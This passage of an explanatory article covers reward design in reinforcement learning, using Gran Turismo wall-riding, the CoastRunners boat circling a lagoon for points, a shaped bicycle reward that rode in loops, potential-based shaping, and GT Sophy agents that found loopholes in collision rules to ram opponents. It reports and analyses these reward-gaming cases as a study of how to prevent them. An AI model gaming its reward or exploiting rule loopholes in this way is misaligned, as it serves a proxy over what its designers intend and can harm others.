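The angle of impact matters about as much. If the car hits the wall at 20 degrees and doesn't bounce, it loses the 10 metres per second directed into the wall, and friction reduces its speed along the wall by 3 metres per second. The car then starts the bend at 25 metres per second instead of 30.

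The calculation still leaves out damage, penalties and the chance that the impact turns the car the wrong way. Whether hitting a wall shortens a lap therefore depends on the bend, the wall and the car, and in a game the designers decide how severe the consequences of contact are.

### What happened to cars that touched walls

The Gran Turismo agent lost 1.4 seconds when its reactions were delayed. It braked too late and hit the wall, so it lost time from both the braking and the impact. A deliberate slide along the wall would avoid the loss from braking.

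Jaritz and colleagues saw collisions become rarer in the rally game even though the reward did not penalise them and the agent's effective horizon was only 3.3 seconds, based on the settings listed in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. An agent with a short horizon gives little weight to delayed consequences, but a car that runs into an obstacle loses speed at once. This may be why the agent learned to avoid some collisions while the original reward still let it slide along the guard rail.

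Chisari and colleagues raced their miniature car between real walls. They write that touching a wall either causes an accident or slows the car drastically, and they trained the agent with a safety margin to keep it away. They give no timings for contact. Their agent also had little chance to discover wall-riding, because it first learned in a simulator where an attempt ended only once the car was far outside the track. The simulator seems to have had no solid walls, only a boundary defined in the reward formula.

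### Ross Chastain at Martinsville

The clearest evidence that hitting a wall can be faster comes from a real race. On 30 October 2022, Ross Chastain was tenth on the last lap at Martinsville Speedway, a half-mile oval in Virginia, and needed more points to reach the final round of NASCAR's stock-car championship. He shifted up to fifth gear, put his car against the outside wall at the start of the last two turns and kept the throttle open. According to NASCAR's *Ross Chastain clinches Championship 4 berth at buzzer with video-game move* (2022), he passed five cars to finish fifth and set the fastest lap ever run at the track in NASCAR's top series.

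NASCAR's *Christopher Bell wins his way into Championship 4; title field set* (2022) reports that the lap took 18.845 seconds, 0.864 seconds less than the best qualifying lap for that race. Chastain moved up to fourth in the official results when inspectors disqualified a car ahead of him for being too light.

The physicist Leslie-Pelecky, in *Dr. Diandra*, explains Chastain's move in the same terms as the model above. His previous lap took 20.758 seconds, and he drove the first half of the last lap normally, so the whole gain came from the second half. She estimates that a car needs about 7,800 pounds of sideways force to take the turn at 80 miles per hour. At the 122 miles per hour she assumes for Chastain's entry, it needs about 18,100 pounds, or almost 5 times the force of gravity on the car.

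With her speeds and turn radius of 202 feet, a limit of 80 miles per hour without the wall, and the same wall friction of 0.3, the formula for the wall car gives a saving of about 1.1 seconds. That is the right order of magnitude, though the formula leaves out Chastain's open throttle and the time other drivers lose by braking before the turn. It also assumes a flat road, while oval tracks have banked turns, where part of the road's upward push helps turn the car, as University of Richmond Magazine's *The fastest way to learn about physics* explains.

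But the gain depended on a short horizon, in effect half a lap. Chastain finished with a broken control arm (part of the suspension) and no brakes. On any earlier lap this damage would have ruined his race, but on the last one he only had to reach the finish line. Riding the wall was faster through the turn but would have been far slower over the next ten laps, so the two explanations can both be true of the same manoeuvre. A simulated car that never breaks could repeat it at every bend.

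Chastain got the idea from a 2005 NASCAR video game in which his brother had used the move against him. Joey Logano, a rival he passed, had also used it in a video game as a child and recalled, "That's how you made speed in the video game." These accounts concern other games with different physics, but they make it more plausible that the Gran Turismo agents had found a faster way around the track.

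Other attempts at the move turned out worse. In 2021 Kyle Larson deliberately rode the wall through the last two turns at Darlington, another oval, to try to take the lead. He reached the leader's bumper but could not pass, and he heavily damaged the right side of his car, according to NASCAR's *Kyle Larson carries Hendrick Motorsports with ‘go for broke’ video game move* (2021). He had enough points to take the risk. Chastain's success is famous partly because it was so unusual, so it shows that riding the wall can be faster, but not how often it is.

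### Writing the missing rule

If the wall really is faster, someone has to decide what drivers may not do and write it into the rules or the reward. GT Sophy's corner-cutting at Le Mans is the simplest example. Raw lap time was a poor proxy for the official result, which included a 28-second penalty. A longer horizon would only have helped the agent find better shortcuts.

Training on the official time, penalties included, would fix this in principle. But discounting could make the penalty negligible if it came long after the cut. With γ = 0.98 and ten steps a second, a penalty one minute later counts for about five millionths of its size. Sony AI instead penalized the agent immediately, at every step with more than two tyres off the tarmac or kerbs, and made the penalty depend on speed.

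NASCAR had no rule that specifically banned riding the wall, and it let Chastain's result stand. Some competitors had asked for a rule change before the season's last race, NBC Sports reported. Logano wanted one because he expected drivers to copy the move in every race. In January 2023, NASCAR (2023) announced that it would penalise such moves with lost time or a lost lap. It relied on the existing wording of a rule against endangering competitors, officials and spectators, which it applies case by case.

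That approach leaves room for dispute about what counts. At Martinsville in November 2024, Christopher Bell's car slid into the outside wall on the last lap and scraped along it to the finish. Officials ruled it a safety violation and dropped him to 22nd, which kept him out of the championship final. His crew chief, who was arguing for the result to stand, told NASCAR (2024) that Bell had only tried to make the corner and that the lap was a full second slower than the one before. The senior official called the ruling straightforward and would not speculate about Bell's intent. The Gran Turismo penalty requires no such judgement because it applies whenever a car touches the wall, whether or not the contact was deliberate or gained time.

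## A boat and a bicycle that went in circles

A car that scrapes along a wall still gets round the track, because it earns its reward only by moving forward. But if an agent can collect a reward, go back to where it was and collect it again, the best policy may be to repeat the same few seconds forever. The best-known examples are a boat in a video game and a simulated bicycle. The bicycle case also led to a theorem about which extra rewards a designer can safely add.

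### A boat race without a finish

In the game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players score points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress around the course.

OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for comparing learning systems on racing games, assuming that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes how an agent trained on the game found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although the agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the course, it scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than a boat can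 score by completing the course in the normal way.

That 20% lead is little evidence of racing skill. OpenAI doesn't report what the human players were trying to do, but if they were racing for the finish, they had a different goal from the agent. A benchmark that records only scores would still rank the agent above them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that finishing the race earns 500 points and ends the game, while each 10-second lap of the lagoon earns 30 points. After 17 laps, or 170 seconds, the circling boat has 510 points, and every further lap adds to its lead. Raising the bonus to 5,000 points only delays this to lap 167, almost 28 minutes in. A finish bonus therefore makes finishing the better choice only if the game ends before the boat can earn more by circling.

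Discounting also changes this comparison, but differently than at the bend, where a longer horizon made the agent brake. Let $g$ be the discount factor over 10 seconds, and suppose the boat needs 60 seconds to finish and hits no targets on the way. Circling forever is worth $30g/(1-g)$ and finishing is worth $500g^6$.

| Discount per 10 seconds | Circling forever | Finishing | Better choice for the agent |
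|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 8 | Circling |
| 0.8 | 120 | 131 | Finishing |
| 0.9 | 270 | 266 | Circling |
| 0.95 | 570 | 368 | Circling |
| 1 (no discounting) | unlimited | 500 | Circling |

The agent finishes the race only if its horizon falls within a narrow range. If the horizon is very short, the finish is too far away to matter, and if it is long, the endless supply of targets outweighs any single bonus. A designer who lengthened the horizon to stop wall-scraping could therefore make circling more attractive.

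Other games also let an agent keep scoring by repeating one trick. Their designers wrote the scoring for people, who would probably get bored of doing this. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list that Krakovna compiled, includes an agent that stayed on the first floor in Elevator Action and killed the same enemy over and over. Another, in Q*bert, lured an opponent off a cliff, earned enough points for an extra life, and repeated the trick indefinitely. A pinball agent nudged the table so that the ball kept rolling back and forth over a high-scoring switch.

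### What OpenAI proposed

Besides more careful reward design, OpenAI suggested three remedies. An agent could learn from human demonstrations instead of maximising a score, and it would then try to finish the race because nearly everyone would. People could also rate the agent's attempts or share control with it, and OpenAI thought a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling. Finally, an agent could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward for a new one. In a racing game, that reward would probably favour finishing.

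OpenAI does not report testing any of these proposals on CoastRunners, and it admits weaknesses, mainly in the last one. An agent might train on many racing games in which leaving the road carries only a small penalty, and then wrongly treat leaving the road as harmless where the consequences are more serious. A neural network that infers the new reward may also assign high values to situations that correspond to no sensible goal. This second weakness could affect any reward that a network learns, including one learned from human judgements.

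Demonstrations have a limitation that OpenAI doesn't mention. An agent that only copies people has no obvious way to beat them, and beating them was the goal of the Gran Turismo work.

A simpler fix would be to count each target only once per race. This would stop the lagoon loop, but a designer would think of it only after seeing or imagining the loop. OpenAI's proposals are more ambitious because they add information, missing from the score, about what people want.

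### The bicycle that could ride away for free

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal.

Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes an agent that learned only to balance. It received the bicycle's lean, the speed and acceleration of that lean, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. At each step it chose how hard to twist the handlebars and whether to shift its weight to one side. The only feedback was a penalty for falling over. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres. On average, agents fell about 500 times before they learned to balance, and training stopped once they could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

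A rider this clumsy would almost never reach a distant goal by chance, so a reward for arriving would be extremely sparse. Designers often respond with reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 proposed teaching animals complex behaviour by guiding them through simple actions.

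Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded their agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. In Krakovna's list, the bicycle circles the goal, but a circle centred exactly on the goal would earn nothing because the distance never changes. Randløv and Alstrøm describe circles around the starting point, which fits the reward much better, since half of each circle brings the bicycle closer to the goal. A steady circle is also a stable way to ride.

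A ten-step loop shows the flaw. Suppose the bicycle gets 1 metre closer to the goal on each of the first five steps and 1 metre further away on each of the next five. If it gets 1 point per metre of approach and nothing for retreat, it earns 5 points per lap. If the designer also subtracts 1 point per metre of retreat, the lap earns 5 − 5 = 0.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) proves that an approach-only reward is positive on a closed loop of any shape, provided the distance to the goal changes along it. The agent ends each loop at its original distance from the goal, so it moves toward the goal as much as it moves away, but the reward counts only the movement toward it.

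Krakovna's list also includes a soccer robot that earned extra reward for touching the ball. The robot learned to go up to the ball and vibrate against it, touching it as often as possible.

### Extra rewards that cancel out

Charging for retreat works because the gains and losses around a loop cancel. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this idea into a general rule, with the bicycle as one of their motivations. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might be minus the distance to the goal. On each step from a state $s$ to a state $s'$, the agent then receives an extra reward of

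$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Their theorem says that adding this term to any reward function leaves the best policies unchanged. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, restates it along with a short proof. Discount the extra rewards in the usual way and add them up:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \big(\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)\big) + \dots$$

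The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next one. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If $F_t$ is the extra reward for moving from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, only two terms remain after $T$ steps:

$$F_0 + \gamma F_1 + \gamma^2 F_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}F_{T-1} \;=\; \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

As $T$ grows, $\gamma^T$ shrinks towards zero, and so does the first term. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. The extra rewards therefore add the same amount to the return of every policy from that state, so they don't change how the policies rank.

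As a check, suppose the bicycle starts 10 metres from the goal and moves 1 metre per step, with a discount factor of 0.99. The potential is minus the distance to the goal. The table gives the discounted sum of the extra rewards for three ways of riding.

| Behaviour | Approach only | Approach minus retreat | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride straight to the goal | 9.6 | 9.6 | 10 |
| Loop forever between 10 and 5 metres away | 51.3 | 2.5 | 10 |
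| Circle the goal forever at 10 metres | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With the approach-only reward, looping earns more than five times as much as arriving. Penalizing retreat nearly fixes this, but looping still earns 2.5 points because each lap's gain comes before its loss, so the loss is discounted slightly more. Including the discount factor γ in the reward removes this remainder. All three behaviours then earn 10 points, so the reward for reaching the goal determines which is best.

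The individual steps still earn different rewards, which helps the agent learn. From 10 metres away, a step towards the goal earns 1.09 points and a step away loses 0.89, so the agent gets immediate feedback. Bahrpeyma cites a 2003 proof by Eric Wiewiora that, for simple learners that keep a table of estimated values, adding the potential-based reward has the same effect as using the potential as the initial estimates.

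Evan Porteus had established a similar result in 1975, according to *Reward Shaping*, but Ng and his co-authors also proved a partial converse. If the designer assumes nothing about the environment or its main reward, no other kind of extra reward based on the agent's transitions is guaranteed to preserve the best policies, apart from trivial changes such as rescaling the whole reward. A designer who knows more has more freedom, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of changes that preserve the best policies.

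### What the theorem requires

The proof depends on the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ disappearing. In a task that never ends, this happens if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In a task that ends, designers usually set the potential to zero in every final state, because otherwise the agent could gain by choosing where to end. A time limit leaves a small remainder. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that with a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, this remainder is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

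The original theorem also assumes that the potential stays fixed during training. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that change over time, provided that each step uses the potential of the old state at the time the agent leaves it and the potential of the next state at the time the agent arrives. These conditions are easy to get wrong. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), researchers published a method in 2015 for converting any reward into a potential-based one, but others showed in 2022 that the conversion can change the best policy.

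Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem covers only the best policy, not how quickly or safely an agent learns it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this in a simulated 9-by-9 grid. The agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite corner through a single gap in a line of wall or lava. It could see only a 7-by-7 patch of the grid. They trained ten agents for each combination of reward and obstacle. The table gives the average success rate over training.

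| Extra reward | Wall | Lava |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Approach only, straight-line distance | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Potential-based, straight-line distance | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Potential-based, shortest open path | 0.88 | 0.84 |

The approach-only reward applies the bicycle's reward to a grid. None of the 20 agents that received it learned the wall task, and in tests they went in loops almost every time. Agents without any extra reward learned the task well, so the bonus prevented learning. The potential-based reward with straight-line distance used the same distances and didn't prevent learning, but it didn't clearly help either.

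It did make agents die more often early in training. The potential was zero in final states, which included falling into lava, and negative everywhere else. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava therefore earned an immediate bonus of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The discounted bonuses add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying was never the best policy, but agents early in training had not yet learned this. In the first 500,000 steps, agents with this reward died in 53% of their attempts, compared with 23% for agents without any extra reward.

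A few agents went in circles even with a potential-based reward. When the researchers limited the agents' view to 5 by 5 squares, three of the ten agents rewarded by shortest path never learned the wall task. The researchers suspected a side effect of the formula, which gives an agent far from the goal a small reward on every step even if it stands still. They shifted the potential so that standing still brought a small penalty instead, but two out of ten agents still failed, for unknown reasons.

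### Why the progress reward is not protected

The progress reward that Fuchs and colleagues used in Gran Turismo, $cp_t - cp_{t-1}$, looks a lot like a potential-based term whose potential is the distance the car has covered. But it lacks the factor γ, and it is the main reward rather than a term added to another reward.

Adding the missing γ would not help, because the return from the progress reward would then be $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every policy. A car on a record lap would score the same as a parked one. A potential-based term has no influence on which policy is best, so it can't distort the objective, but it can't serve as the objective either.

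Leaving out γ is what gives the progress reward its content. Rearranging the sum in the same way as before gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) \;-\; \Phi(s_0)$$

The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to 1, so the first term on the right is a weighted average of the car's future positions. The agent tries to be as far along the track as possible on average, with the near future counting most. With γ = 0.98 and ten steps a second, the next five seconds get almost two thirds of the weight. In the invented bend, the car that scraped along the wall ended up 4 metres behind, but by this average it was 8.6 metres ahead. The theorem doesn't prevent this preference, because the preference comes from the main reward.

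A designer could meet the theorem's conditions by subtracting 1 point on every step until the agent crosses the finish line and adding progress as a potential-based term. A faster lap takes fewer steps, so it has a higher return whatever the discount factor. But on a 76-second lap with γ = 0.98, finishing a tenth of a second sooner raises the return by only about two ten-millionths of a point. The potential-based term adds the same constant to both laps' returns, so it doesn't change this difference. Noise in training would almost certainly hide the difference, so the designer would still need a longer horizon.

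The theorem also helps explain why the wall penalty cannot be potential-based. Suppose a designer gave a lower potential to every state in which the car touches a wall. The car would lose points when it hit the wall and regain them when it left, and after discounting, the contact would make no difference to the total. Such a penalty could never make the wall a worse choice. Fuchs and colleagues wanted to change the best policy, so they needed a penalty that the car could not recover by leaving the wall.

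### A wrong main reward stays wrong

Suppose OpenAI had kept the game's score as the reward in CoastRunners and added a potential-based bonus for position along the course. The bonus would add the same amount to the boat's return whether it circled or finished. By the theorem, if circling in the lagoon was the best policy before, it would still be the best policy afterwards. The agent might discover the rest of the course sooner, but finishing would not earn it a higher return than circling.

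Whether the theorem could have helped depends on which reward counts as the main one. In DeepMind's article on specification gaming, Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as a shaping reward and finishing the race as the real task. On that reading, the boat's reward had the same flaw as the bicycle's, and a designer could correct it by replacing the target reward with a potential-based term. In OpenAI's account, however, the agent was trained to maximise the score and got no separate reward for finishing, so without the targets it would have had no reward to learn from.

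OpenAI ran the experiment, and its account fits the training setup better than DeepMind's does. DeepMind's account fits the game's design, since the designers presumably put targets along the route to draw players around it. The game had no reward for finishing, so OpenAI would have had to add one before it could use the theorem.

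## The racing agents that found loopholes in collision rules

When Sony AI prepared GT Sophy to race against people, the agent had to be fair as well as fast, but nobody had an exact definition of fair racing. This made the task harder than correcting a car that scrapes along a wall or a bicycle that rides in circles. Once designers have seen those behaviors, they can say exactly what is wrong and write a formula that rules it out.

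Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) report in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* that the progress reward, with penalties for leaving the track and touching walls, made the agent fast but did not make it try to win. It learned to follow a fast enough opponent and collect reward for progress without risking a crash. The team therefore added a passing bonus, which rewards the agent for every metre it gains on a nearby opponent and penalizes it for every metre it loses. They included the penalty partly so that the agent could not accumulate reward by repeatedly losing and regaining ground, which was the flaw in the bicycle's reward.

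The bonus covers opponents from 40 metres ahead of the agent to 20 metres behind it. An agent that starts 40 metres behind a rival and ends up 20 metres in front collects 60 metres' worth of bonus. It collects the same amount if it gets there by knocking the rival off the road, so the reward also had to discourage collisions.

### Contact and blame

The game signals when the agent touches another car or a wall. But touching a car isn't always an offence. Light, accidental contact is common in racing, and drivers accept it. Human judges called stewards review incidents and decide who, if anyone, deserves a penalty. In Gran Turismo, a penalty forces the car to slow to 100 km/h in certain zones. The stewards' rules are ambiguous, and their decisions depend on context, such as how the contact affected the cars immediately afterwards.

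Stewards can also penalise one driver for another's mistake. If a driver brakes for a bend a fraction of a second early, the car behind may run into them and may well get the penalty. Wurman and colleagues point out that nothing like this happens in Go or chess.

The team could not have stewards score the training because there was too much racing to watch. On one track, the agent drove for more than 45,000 hours before its solo lap times stopped improving. The designers needed a formula to score every step in place of the stewards.

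### A penalty for every collision

Sony AI's first formula penalised the agent for any collision, according to the company's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022). In tests against some of the best players at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes the game, the agent sometimes braked when other cars were near or gave way as they approached. It was penalised even for collisions that other drivers caused, and it could avoid those only by keeping its distance. Sony AI feared that opponents would notice the agent giving way and bully it off the road.

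To show the effect more clearly, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove alone.

This resembles the car that stood still under a heavy wall penalty, but the agent gave up much less, because it could still collect progress on the empty road. If the agent had the passing bonus in its published form, it lost at most 60 metres' worth of bonus for each car that went by, and nothing more once that car was over 40 metres ahead. The published reward has no term for finishing position, so coming last brings no separate penalty.

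### Penalising only the driver at fault

The team next tried to penalise the agent only for collisions it caused. They considered training a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, on past collisions marked with the driver at fault, but they didn't have enough labelled collisions. Alisa Devlic, a researcher on the project, recalls in Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) that they had neither precise rules nor a dataset to learn from.

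So the team wrote rules by hand, using the few examples they had and conversations with stewards who judge online races. They tried several versions, and each produced an agent that found ways to hit opponents without being penalized. Wurman and colleagues also report that the agents became much too aggressive as the team tried to model blame more accurately.

Because the agent influences which collisions happen, a rule that is accurate for ordinary racing can become inaccurate during training. Suppose a rule matches the stewards' decisions on 95 out of 100 ordinary collisions and wrongly clears the agent in the other 5. The agent is penalised for most kinds of contact but gains ground without a penalty in collisions like those 5, so training makes them more frequent. The rule can then be wrong about most of the trained agent's collisions. Penalising every collision is also inaccurate, since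 it punishes drivers who weren't at fault, but it never lets the agent hit someone without a penalty.

Sony AI does not describe the individual loopholes. A simple hypothetical example is a rule that the car behind is always at fault. An agent could swerve in front of a faster car and brake, and the other driver would get the blame for the crash.

Just over a week before GT Sophy's first event against top players, the team raced its latest agents against Polyphony Digital's experts. (Project lead Peter Wurman recalled it as two weeks in Digital Trends' *Gran Turismo Sophy devs explain how it taught an AI racer*.) The agents pushed opponents out of the way by crashing into them and blocked too aggressively when others tried to pass. The experts warned that officials would throw such agents out of the event. Sony AI's retrospective says the agents were crashing "on purpose", but training can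 produce this behaviour without intent if crashing gains ground and isn't penalised.

### Three penalties added together

A policy for racing in traffic typically took 7 to 12 days to train, so the team had time for about one more round. They went back to penalising every collision, but only lightly, and added larger penalties for collisions that were probably the agent's fault.

Let $c_i$ be 1 if the agent is touching opponent $i$ and 0 otherwise. The any-collision penalty is

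$$R_{\text{any}} = -\max_i c_i$$

This subtracts 1 for contact, however many cars the agent touches and whoever is to blame.

For the rear-end penalty, let $a_i$ be 1 if opponent $i$ is further along the track than the agent and 0 otherwise, and let $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ be the two cars' velocities:

$$R_{\text{rear}} = -\sum_i c_i\, a_i\, \lVert \mathbf{v} - \mathbf{v}_i \rVert^2$$

The penalty for hitting another car depends on the difference between the two cars' velocities, whereas the wall penalty depends on the car's own speed. If the agent touches a car ahead that is 1 metre per second slower, it loses 1 point before weighting, even if both are travelling at about 300 km/h. If the difference is 10 metres per second, it loses 100. The agent therefore loses few points for a slight bump when the driver in front brakes early, and many more for a heavy shunt.

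The unsporting-collision penalty is

$$R_{\text{unsporting}} = -\max_i u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is 1 if the agent runs into the back of opponent $i$ or sideswipes it on a straight. It is also 1 if the two cars collide in a bend, unless the opponent ran into the agent from behind. The team used this penalty only on the Circuit de la Sarthe, the Le Mans track, where speeds are highest. Raising the penalty for any collision there had made the agent very timid.

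The designers multiplied each penalty by a weight and added the results. The table lists the penalties for some common collisions at Sarthe.

| Collision | Any-collision | Rear-end | Unsporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs into a car ahead on a straight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent sideswipes a car on a straight | Yes | Only if that car is ahead | Yes |
| Two cars touch side by side in a bend | Yes | Only if the other car is ahead | Yes |
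| Another car runs into the agent from behind | Yes | No | No |

The rear-end and unsporting penalties still rely on rough rules about blame, which an agent could exploit. If it tricks another driver into hitting it from behind, it avoids both. It still receives the any-collision penalty, which is why Sony AI credits that penalty with closing the loopholes. But because the penalty is small, a collision that gains the agent enough ground can still increase its total reward.

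The reward has eight components, and none penalises blocking. The passing bonus encourages it, since an agent that keeps a rival behind avoids losing ground. The team could restrain blocking only indirectly, through the agent's training, the choice of which agents to race, and penalties for the collisions that blocking caused.

Wurman and colleagues also trained some agents without the any-collision penalty and others with no collision penalties at all, then raced them in teams of four against copies of GT Sophy at Sarthe. The agents became notably more aggressive as the researchers removed penalties, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike. The agents that lacked only the any-collision penalty still had the two penalties based on blame, so those two were not enough on their own to prevent unsportsmanlike driving.

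Later Gran Turismo agents use a similar combination. Lee and colleagues combine a fixed penalty for any contact with one that grows with the square of the speed difference. The GT Sophy reward listed in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* has a constant penalty for every collision and a more complex one intended to depend on fault.

### Why the agents were less timid this time

A penalty for every collision had made the early agents timid, but later agents did not become timid when it was reintroduced. Sony AI gives two reasons: the agents had become better at driving around other cars, and they had trained against better opponents.

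Skill matters because the agent weighs the gain from a pass against the risk of a collision. Suppose a pass earns 10 points and a collision loses 100. If the agent collides in 20% of its attempts, an attempt loses 10 points on average, so the agent does better by staying behind. If it collides in only 5%, an attempt gains 5 points on average. The same penalty can therefore make an agent look timid or confident, depending on its skill.

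Some of the improvement came from how the designers described other cars to the agent. They first tried up to two dozen virtual rays that measured the distance to the nearest car in each direction. A car could sit undetected between two rays, and the rays did not directly measure whether it was slowing down. The designers then tried a grid around the agent, but it could not show a second car in the same cell, and the agent's predictions could jump when a car crossed between cells.

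The final version listed the cars ahead and behind, from nearest to farthest, with each car's position, velocity and acceleration. On most tracks it covered 60 metres ahead and 20 metres behind. An agent that cannot tell when the car in front is braking can avoid hitting it only by staying well back, so poor information can produce the same caution as a heavy penalty.

### Two events against top players

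On 2 July 2021, four copies of GT Sophy raced four of the world's best Gran Turismo players on three tracks. Sony called the event Race Together and held a rematch on 21 October with the same tracks, cars and players. Drivers earned points in each race, from 10 for first place down to 1 for last, and the race at Sarthe counted double.

| Event | GT Sophy's score | Humans' score | Contact rulings against GT Sophy | Contact rulings against the humans |
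|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 70 | 86 | 2 infractions, 1 warning | 1 infraction |
| October | 104 | 52 | 2 penalties (Sarthe only) | 1 penalty, 2 warnings (Sarthe only) |

The hurried repair in July worked well enough to keep the agents in the event. There were too few rulings to tell which side drove more cleanly, and the October figures cover only the race with the most incidents. Still, they suggest that the October agents won by a wide margin without a sharp increase in fouls.

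In July the agents were also too timid at times. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) describes the last lap at Sarthe, where one agent overtook Tomoaki Yamanaka for second place, then braked and let him by when he attacked on the next straight. Michael Spranger of Sony AI told Digital Trends that testers had called the agent too aggressive, and that it then lost because it was too timid.

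Sony AI traced the problem to gaps in the agent's training rather than to the new collision penalties. The opponents used in training could not catch up once the agent had passed them, so it had little practice at being overtaken. It had also rarely trained with a car 30 to 75 metres ahead. When a car was at that distance, the agent relied too heavily on a signal that showed only that a car was somewhere in front, and it drove slower than it needed to.

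In the 111 days between the events, the team removed that signal, added training situations with cars at those distances, and built stronger opponents. A new test imitated Yamanaka's pass and let them discard agents that braked under pressure. Wurman and colleagues also mention small changes to the reward, so the penalties may have contributed to the timidity.

The start at Sarthe remained difficult because all eight cars reached the first tight turns together. Eight copies of GT Sophy might get through fairly smoothly, but human drivers made the start chaotic. The team tried many versions of the reward before the test drivers accepted one. In October the agents used a separate policy for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one. Even so, the agent that started in front hit a human driver's car in the first turns, slid off the track and fell to last place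 before recovering to win the race.

### One reward, three kinds of opponent

The timid driving in July had causes outside the reward. One was the choice of training opponents, which Sony AI later tested directly. The researchers trained five agents from scratch against each of three populations of opponents, then raced them in teams of four against the October version of GT Sophy at Sarthe. A team score of 19.5 would have been a tie. They also counted "questionable collisions", a rough measure of contact that might earn a penalty.

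| Training opponents | Result against GT Sophy |
|---|---|
| Mixture of the game's built-in drivers and well-behaved trained agents | Best of the three on both score and collisions |
| Built-in drivers only | Middling scores, many collisions |
| Trained agents prone to causing accidents | Few risks taken near opponents, uncompetitive |

Sony AI compares the last group's behaviour to learned helplessness, the psychological term for giving up after repeated bad experiences. But keeping away from other cars may have been a good way to raise their return in the races they trained in, because their opponents were likely to crash into them and the reward penalised every crash. It was a poor policy against GT Sophy, which they could have raced closely in safety.

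The agents trained only against built-in drivers are harder to interpret. Wurman and colleagues write that these agents learned to be too aggressive, whereas Sony AI says in its article that they met too little variety to learn how to handle other kinds of driver. Collision counts can't distinguish between these explanations, because either problem could cause collisions.

Training against copies of itself would not have solved the problem either. A human may brake slightly earlier than the copies do, and an agent that has never encountered this will run into the back of the human's car.

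The experiment had only five agents per population, so its results are rough, but it shows that a reward function alone does not determine how an agent behaves. The return also depends on what the other drivers do, so the best policy for the same reward function can be aggressive against one group of opponents and cautious against another.

### How much of this was hand-tuning?

In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published for the GT Sophy paper, one referee objected that the team had used human guidance nearly everywhere. People had designed the inputs and the reward, picked the training opponents and chosen which version of the agent to race. The referee thought this fitted poorly with the idea of an agent that learns from experience alone, and noted that the work covered only Gran Turismo. The researchers replied that human judgement was necessary because the objective included an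 imprecise idea of sportsmanship. They considered this one of the lessons of the project.

The researchers' methods support part of the objection. They used different reward weights on each of the three tracks and needed the unsporting-collision penalty on only one, so the reward formula did not carry over unchanged even within a single game.

The team also chose which version of the agent to race from thousands saved during training. The agent's abilities kept fluctuating after its overall performance had levelled off, and the last version was usually not the best. The team filtered the saved versions automatically by lap time, collisions and time off the track, then ran the remaining ones through set tests. A committee reviewed the results and videos, and the finalists raced against one another and against human test drivers. A second referee called this selection crucial and asked the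 researchers to describe it in the main text, but they kept the details in the methods section for lack of space.

The agents' conduct in October is therefore evidence about the whole process, including the people who rejected badly behaved versions. The experiment on training opponents is a partial check, because the researchers used the last version of each agent instead of picking the best. The agents trained against mixed opponents still did better than the others, which shows that the training helped, but not that stewards would have accepted those agents.

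GT Sophy was at first limited to three tracks, but by March 2025 players of Gran Turismo 7 could race against it on 19, with a choice of more than 500 cars. This weakens the argument that the method worked only in a demonstration, though Sony AI does not say how much tuning each new car or track required.

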